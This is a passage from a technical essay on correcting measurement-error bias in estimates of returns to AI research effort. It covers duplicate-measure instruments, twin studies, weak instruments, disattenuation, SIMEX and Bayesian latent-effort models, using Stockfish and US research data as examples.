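| 30% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Averaging two measures reduces attenuation bias but doesn't remove it, because it only halves the noise variance. The combined estimator is right on average at every noise level, though its standard error rises from 0.01 in the first row of the table to 0.10 in the last.

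Gillen and colleagues applied the method to surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. In one experiment, 783 students chose whether to enter a competition, and men were 19 percentage points more likely to enter. Earlier research had found that this gap persists after controlling for confidence and attitudes to risk. With one set of controls the gap was 11 points, but it fell to 0.6 points when Gillen and colleagues instrumented each control with a duplicate measure. Because the controls were noisy and sex was measured accurately, the original regression had attributed part of the controls' effect to sex. Noise in the measure of research effort distorts the estimate of β in the same way.

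The duplicate measures need independent errors. Gillen and colleagues recommend asking the two versions of a question in different parts of the study and with different numbers, so that participants cannot repeat an earlier answer. Records of AI research are not designed this carefully, and two proxies for effort are rarely duplicates. If the number of papers responds to effort on a different scale from the number of authors, the two instrumental-variable estimates converge to different numbers, and their average does not estimate any particular quantity.

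### Twins' reports of their schooling

The best-known use of second measures in economics is in estimating the effect of schooling on wages. In *Estimates of the Economic Returns to Schooling from a New Sample*, Ashenfelter and Krueger (1994) compared identical twins with different amounts of schooling, since twins share genes and a family. They asked each twin about their own schooling and the other's, which gave them two measures of the difference in schooling within each pair. After correcting for reporting errors, they estimated that a year of schooling raises wages by 12% to 16%, more than earlier studies had found.

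Comparing twins makes noise matter more because it discards the schooling they have in common. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the variance in reported schooling reflects true differences and that two twins' reports have a correlation of 0.75. Then only (0.90 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 60% of the variance in the difference between their reports is true, so correcting for noise would raise an estimate of 9% to 15%. The same formula links R to κ in the Jones regression.

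The correction assumes classical errors. This assumption may fail for schooling, because people with little schooling may overstate how much they have, while people with a lot cannot overstate it much. Errors would then fall as true schooling rises. *Measurement Error in Schooling* (2011) tested this in samples of twins and of other siblings, and found that classical models fitted about as well as more flexible ones. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on research effort.

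A more serious objection is that the abler twin may stay in school longer. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) points out that instrumenting then makes the ability bias worse. Random noise shrinks the whole slope, including any part due to ability, and correcting for the noise restores that part too.

The same happens with research effort if researchers move into fields that are having good luck. If this raises the slope that an analyst would get from perfect data in the invented field from 0.8 to 1.0, the ordinary estimate is 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 and the instrumental estimate is 1.0 (own calculation). The ordinary estimate is 0.2 below the true slope. The instrumental estimate is 0.2 above it, because a second noisy measure of effort corrects for noise but not for endogeneity.

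Bound and Solon (1998), in *Double Trouble*, question twin-based estimates of the return to schooling because twins' differences in birth weight are correlated with their differences in both schooling and IQ. They still think the estimates can help set an upper limit on the true return, if ability can only bias the corrected figure upward. An analyst who believes that research effort rises in response to good luck, and never in response to bad luck, could use a corrected λ the same way.

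In his work on schooling, Griliches also noted that a second IQ test solves the problem of noisy scores if ability is what IQ tests measure, but does not help if the ability that raises wages is something else, such as energy or motivation. Likewise, two careful counts of published authors can remove the counting noise, but they cannot show whether the number of authors drives software progress.

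### Candidate pairs for AI research

When two proxies share errors, some attenuation remains after instrumenting. Write V for the variance of true effort after adjusting for efficiency. Any covariance between the errors now adds to the covariance of the proxies, so the instrumental estimate is

λ × V ÷ [V + Cov(v₁, v₂)]

If both proxies are equally noisy and their errors have correlation q, this equals λκ ÷ [κ + q(1 − κ)]. The table shows the share of λ that the analyst recovers (own calculations).

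| Correlation of the errors, q | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |

In the last row, instrumenting does not reduce the attenuation bias. The two proxies also look more reliable than they are. If κ is 0.6 and q is 0.5, estimating κ from the agreement between them gives 0.8, and this error cannot be detected from the two series alone.

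Counts of papers and unique authors from the same database share the errors from mislabelled papers, and both jump if the database starts to cover a new conference. Errors in matching names affect only the author count, so q is below 1, but probably not by much. A better second measure would come from a database that assigns subjects differently, or from a sample of papers that the analyst labels by hand.

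Staff counts and job postings come from separate records, so a clerical error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. But postings measure hiring rather than the size of the workforce: a company with 2,000 researchers that has stopped hiring posts no jobs. Postings could therefore serve as an instrument for the change in staff, with a lag of some months between the advertisement and the first day at work. One advertisement may cover ten jobs, but this is not a problem if the number of jobs per advertisement varies at random, since an instrument need not be on the same scale as the variable it predicts. The larger worry is that companies advertise more after a promising result.

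Staff and compute are separate inputs into research, not repeat measurements of the same thing. If effort combines them as I = L^s E^(1−s), then when compute is scarce relative to staff, staff overstate effort and compute understates it. The "errors" are negatively correlated, so instrumenting one with the other overcorrects. Suppose s is one third, both inputs vary equally after the adjustment for efficiency, and their correlation is then 0.5. Instrumenting staff with compute gives 1.67λ, and instrumenting compute with staff gives 1.33λ (own calculations). The analyst should combine the inputs first and look for a second measure of each.

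Test counts and processor hours are both available in principle for Stockfish, whose tests run on volunteers' computers. But extra computers on the platform and repeated versions of one idea raise both measures, so processor hours share the main errors in the test count. The number of different developers who submitted tests in a given week would share fewer of these errors.

Paired records of spending can differ systematically. The National Academies' *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005) describes Hall and Long's comparison of companies' research spending in the official US survey for 1991 and 1992 with the figures in their annual filings to the financial regulator. The records differed because financial and calendar years did not match, some records included research done abroad, and companies defined research differently. Little of this difference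 is random noise. If a company moves research overseas, its domestic spending series diverges from its global one, and instrumenting does not remove that divergence. The survey data were confidential, so Hall and Long could not publish detailed tables, and the comparison gives no reliability figure that others could use.

An analyst who suspects shared errors can still put bounds on the slope. Li (2025), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Linear Instrumental Variables Models*, derives such bounds for cases where the error is related to the true variable, the other explanatory variables or the instrument, and applies them to data on twins. For papers and authors, if κ is 0.6 and q is between 0.5 and 0.8, the true λ is 1.33 to 1.53 times the instrumental estimate (own calculation).

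### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak when it is only weakly correlated with the proxy after adjusting for the other variables. The covariance in the denominator is then close to zero, so small chance variations in it change the estimate greatly. Hausman adds that the usual standard errors become unreliable, so an analyst may see no sign of a problem. The risk grows with the noise in the proxy and with the number of instruments.

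A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic should be above 10 in the regression that predicts the proxy from the instrument. In the invented field, the second proxy explains 24% of the first one's remaining variance. Ten yearly readings would give an F-statistic of about 2, and reaching 10 would take about 35 (own calculations). Few data series on AI research are that long.

Adding more instruments can bring back attenuation bias, because each one lets the first step fit the proxy more closely, including its noise. With as many instruments as observations, the prediction would reproduce the proxy exactly, and the estimate would be the same as in the ordinary regression.

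Jinyong Hahn and Hausman devised a check on instruments that compares two estimates of the slope λ. The first comes from the regression with instruments, and the second from running the reverse regression with the same instruments and inverting its slope. Without instruments, the two estimates bracket λ and may be far apart. With good instruments, both should be close to λ, so a large gap suggests a problem with the instruments.

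The check needs at least two instruments, and therefore at least three measures of effort. With only one instrument, the forward slope is Cov(ln g, ln X₂) ÷ Cov(ln X₁, ln X₂), and inverting the reverse slope gives the same fraction, so the two always agree (own derivation).

Even a valid instrument may not be worth using. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, note that instrumental estimates are also biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows, and argue that ignoring measurement error is sometimes acceptable. In the invented field, suppose that the ordinary estimate of 0.48 has a standard error of 0.2. It then typically misses the true value of 0.8 by 0.38, counting both bias and chance. The instrumental estimate has a standard error of at least 0.2/0.49 = 0.41, so the ordinary estimate is more accurate. With four times as much data, the typical error is 0.34 for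 the ordinary estimate and about 0.20 for the instrumental one, so instrumenting is clearly better (own calculations).

### Nonlinear models

Instrumenting with the second proxy works in the log-linear regression because the noise enters only as a separate term, −λv₁, which is unrelated to that proxy. In a nonlinear model, the effect of the noise generally depends on true effort. The second proxy also depends on true effort, so it is related to the error, and Hausman warns that the standard two-step method no longer converges to the true value.

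If staff and compute are perfect complements, log effort is the smaller of log staff and log compute. Suppose log compute is 0 and measured log staff is off by +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. If true log staff is −1, staff are the bottleneck, and measured log effort is −0.8 or −1.2, which is correct on average. If true log staff is 0, an overcount changes nothing, but an undercount lowers measured log effort to −0.2, so the average is −0.1. The average error in log effort therefore moves from 0 to −0.1 as staff grow, and any instrument that tracks staff will be correlated with that error (own calculation).

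Repeated measurements can still help, but they require different formulas. Hausman describes how he, Whitney Newey and James Powell fitted curves relating household spending on food, clothing and other items to total spending. They used total spending in the second quarter of 1982 to correct for measurement error in the first-quarter figure, and strongly rejected the uncorrected estimates. Susanne Schennach later extended the approach from polynomial curves to more general ones. Nobody appears to have adapted these methods to the models with random shocks that Erdil and colleagues fitted.

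### Reliability from outside the data

Without a usable second proxy, an analyst can calculate κ from an outside estimate of the noise and divide the attenuated coefficient by it. Psychologists call this correction disattenuation.

Dividing by R instead of κ is an easy mistake, because published reliabilities are usually values of R. In the invented field, if log efficiency has a variance of 1, the first proxy's R is 0.85 while its κ is 0.6. Dividing 0.48 by 0.85 gives a λ of 0.57, which is still 29% too low. With the matching correction to β, r is 1.39 instead of 1.6 (own calculations).

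A reliability (R) estimated from another dataset may not apply, because it depends on how much true effort varied there. *Measuring Measurement Error* (Pancost and Schaller, 2021) used 2,552 instrumental regressions from 323 papers in leading economics and finance journals to estimate how noisy the explanatory variables were. On average, over 30% of a variable's variation was noise, and for some proxies the share exceeded 95%. Just 30% noise would mean an R of 0.7, which is impossible for US research effort under the classical assumptions, because R must be at least as large as the share of measured effort's variance that moves with productivity, which is 0.949.

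If the 30% for Stockfish applies to the variance that remains after adjusting for efficiency, κ is 0.7 and r is 1.03. If it applies to the total variance, and efficiency accounts for half of that total, κ is 0.4 and r is 1.36 (own calculations).

It is safer to borrow the size of the error. If recounts suggest that a yearly figure is typically off by 20%, Var(v) is about 0.04, and

κ = 1 − Var(v) ÷ (variance of the proxy after adjusting for efficiency)

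κ is 0.6 if the remaining variance is 0.10, and 0.2 if it is 0.05. A remaining variance below 0.04 is inconsistent with the assumed error variance of 0.04.

The analyst can estimate the size of the error from part of the sample. *Measurement Error Bias in Returns to Education* (Ranasinghe and Hertz, 2008) uses Sri Lankan data in which only some people have two reports of their schooling. It estimates the reliability from this group and uses it to correct the fixed-effects estimates. An AI company could do something similar by keeping detailed time records for a few months and comparing them with its usual headcounts.

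A correction also enlarges the standard error. If κ is known, dividing by it multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so an insignificant result stays insignificant. The US estimate of λ, 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, becomes 2.2 with a standard error of 1.3 at a κ of 0.61. If κ is uncertain, the standard error grows further. For Stockfish, a κ of exactly 0.6 would give a λ of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.13, which would rise to 0.17 if κ had a standard error of 0.1 (own calculations).

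### Simulation-extrapolation

Dividing by κ is exact only for a linear regression. Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which the statisticians J. R. Cook and L. A. Stefanski introduced in 1994, also works for models with no simple formula for the bias. The analyst adds extra noise to the proxy, observes how the estimates change, and extends the pattern backwards to the case of no noise:

1. Obtain an estimate of the noise variance σ² from outside.
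2. Choose a multiple m, such as 0.5, 1 or 2. Add random numbers with variance mσ² to the log proxy, which raises its total noise variance to (1 + m)σ².
3. Refit the model, repeat with new random numbers perhaps a hundred times, and average the estimates.
4. Do the same for the other multiples, and fit a curve to the averages.
5. Extend the curve to m = −1, where the total noise variance is zero.

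The table shows what an analyst would find on average in the invented field, where σ² is 0.04 (own calculations).

| m | Total noise variance | Estimated λ | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| −1 (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The choice of curve in the last step can matter as much as the data. A straight line through the estimates of λ at m = 0 and 2 reaches only 0.59 at m = −1, and a quadratic through all three estimates reaches 0.68. In a linear regression, the inverses of λ and r lie exactly on straight lines, so extending those lines to m = −1 gives the right answers (own derivation). For r, the inverses at m = 2, 1 and 0 are 1.075, 0.925 and 0.775, so the inverse at m = −1 is 0.625, which gives r = 1.6.

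The fourth section suggested adding noise to Stockfish's test counts and refitting the model. This would be the first half of SIMEX, and Erdil and colleagues have published the code. The inverse of r may not change linearly with the noise level in that model, but estimates at several noise levels would show how far the relationship departs from a straight line.

The analyst has to supply the variance of the original noise, because SIMEX does not estimate it. If the analyst assumes a σ² of 0.02 in the invented field when the true value is 0.04, the extrapolation corrects for only half the noise variance and gives a λ of 0.6. The added noise should also resemble the real noise. If errors in headcount last for several years, adding independent yearly errors will give the wrong pattern for how the estimate changes with noise.

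### True effort as a hidden series

A Bayesian model can treat true effort as a series of unknown values and estimate them together with λ and β. It needs three equations for each year t:

- Effort: ln I_t = ln I_(t−1) + average growth + a random change
- Measurement: ln X_t = ln I_t + v_t
- Progress: ln g_t = ln θ − β ln A_t + λ ln I_t + u_t

The analyst also states a prior for each parameter, including the variance of the noise. A computer then draws many combinations of parameters and complete histories of effort, in proportion to how well each fits the priors and the data. The spread of λ/β across these draws measures the uncertainty about r, including the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how noisy the proxy was.

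Each additional proxy gets its own measurement equation, with a separate scale and trend if necessary. The proxies may start in different years, and the analyst can let their errors last for several years or let two proxies from the same database share an error. At least one proxy needs a fixed scale, because otherwise fast-growing effort with a small λ would fit the data as well as slow-growing effort with a large λ.

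The Bayesian estimates by Erdil and colleagues do not do this, but enter the counts of authors as if they were true effort.

With a single proxy, most of the information about noise comes from timing. If a count is too high one year and right the next, its measured growth is first too high and then too low, so noise makes neighbouring growth rates negatively correlated. In the fifth section's example, true growth has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is then −0.17, and it takes about 140 yearly growth rates to distinguish it from zero (own calculation). In shorter series, the estimate of the noise depends almost entirely on its prior.

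Priors can at least prevent absurd results. Suppose the analyst's prior for λ is normal with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Dividing the US estimate of λ by a κ of 0.61 gives 2.2, and combining this with the prior gives 0.87. At a κ of 0.3, division gives 4.4, but the combined estimate is 0.84, because the larger correction also makes the data less informative (own calculations). Both combined estimates are close to the prior mean because these data contain little information about λ.

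Like every other correction for noise, the model overestimates λ if researchers were responding to lucky progress. When progress is unusually fast, the model infers that effort was probably higher than the count, so the inferred history of effort includes that luck.

### Why a correction can explode

The corrected λ is the ordinary estimate divided by κ, so a given error in κ matters far more when κ is small. An error of 0.1 in κ changes the corrected λ by about a tenth if κ is 0.9, and by a third or more if κ is 0.2.

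This is a particular problem for the US data, where a change of 0.01 in R changes κ by about 0.2. Even if an analyst knew that R was between 0.96 and 0.98, which would be very precise, κ could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.61, and the corrected λ anywhere from 2.2 to 6.2 (own calculations).

Using the middle of the range for R understates the average correction. At an R of 0.97, the ordinary estimate has to be multiplied by 2.4. But if 0.96 and 0.98 are equally likely, the average multiple is 3.1, because low values of κ raise the multiple more than high values reduce it. If κ could be arbitrarily close to zero, the average might not be finite, so a median and a range describe the results better than a mean.

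An analyst should therefore report the estimate for a range of κ and say where the range comes from. In *A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models*, DiTraglia and García-Jimeno (2020) show that beliefs about measurement error, endogeneity and the validity of an instrument constrain one another, so the range cannot be chosen freely. They offer a Bayesian method for combining these beliefs. For example, an analyst who believes that κ is at least 0.6 and that a second proxy is a valid instrument should expect the instrumental estimate to be at most 1.67 times the ordinary one. If it is three times as large and the sample is big enough to rule out chance, at least one of those beliefs is wrong.

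To correct r, the analyst should use each κ in the weighted average from the fourth section instead of dividing by it. The US range for κ gives an r between 0.256 and 0.267, even though it gave a λ between 2.2 and 6.2. For Stockfish, values of κ from 0.5 to 0.9 give an r between 0.88 and 1.23 (own calculations), so the assumed κ would determine whether a single corrected figure fell above or below the threshold.
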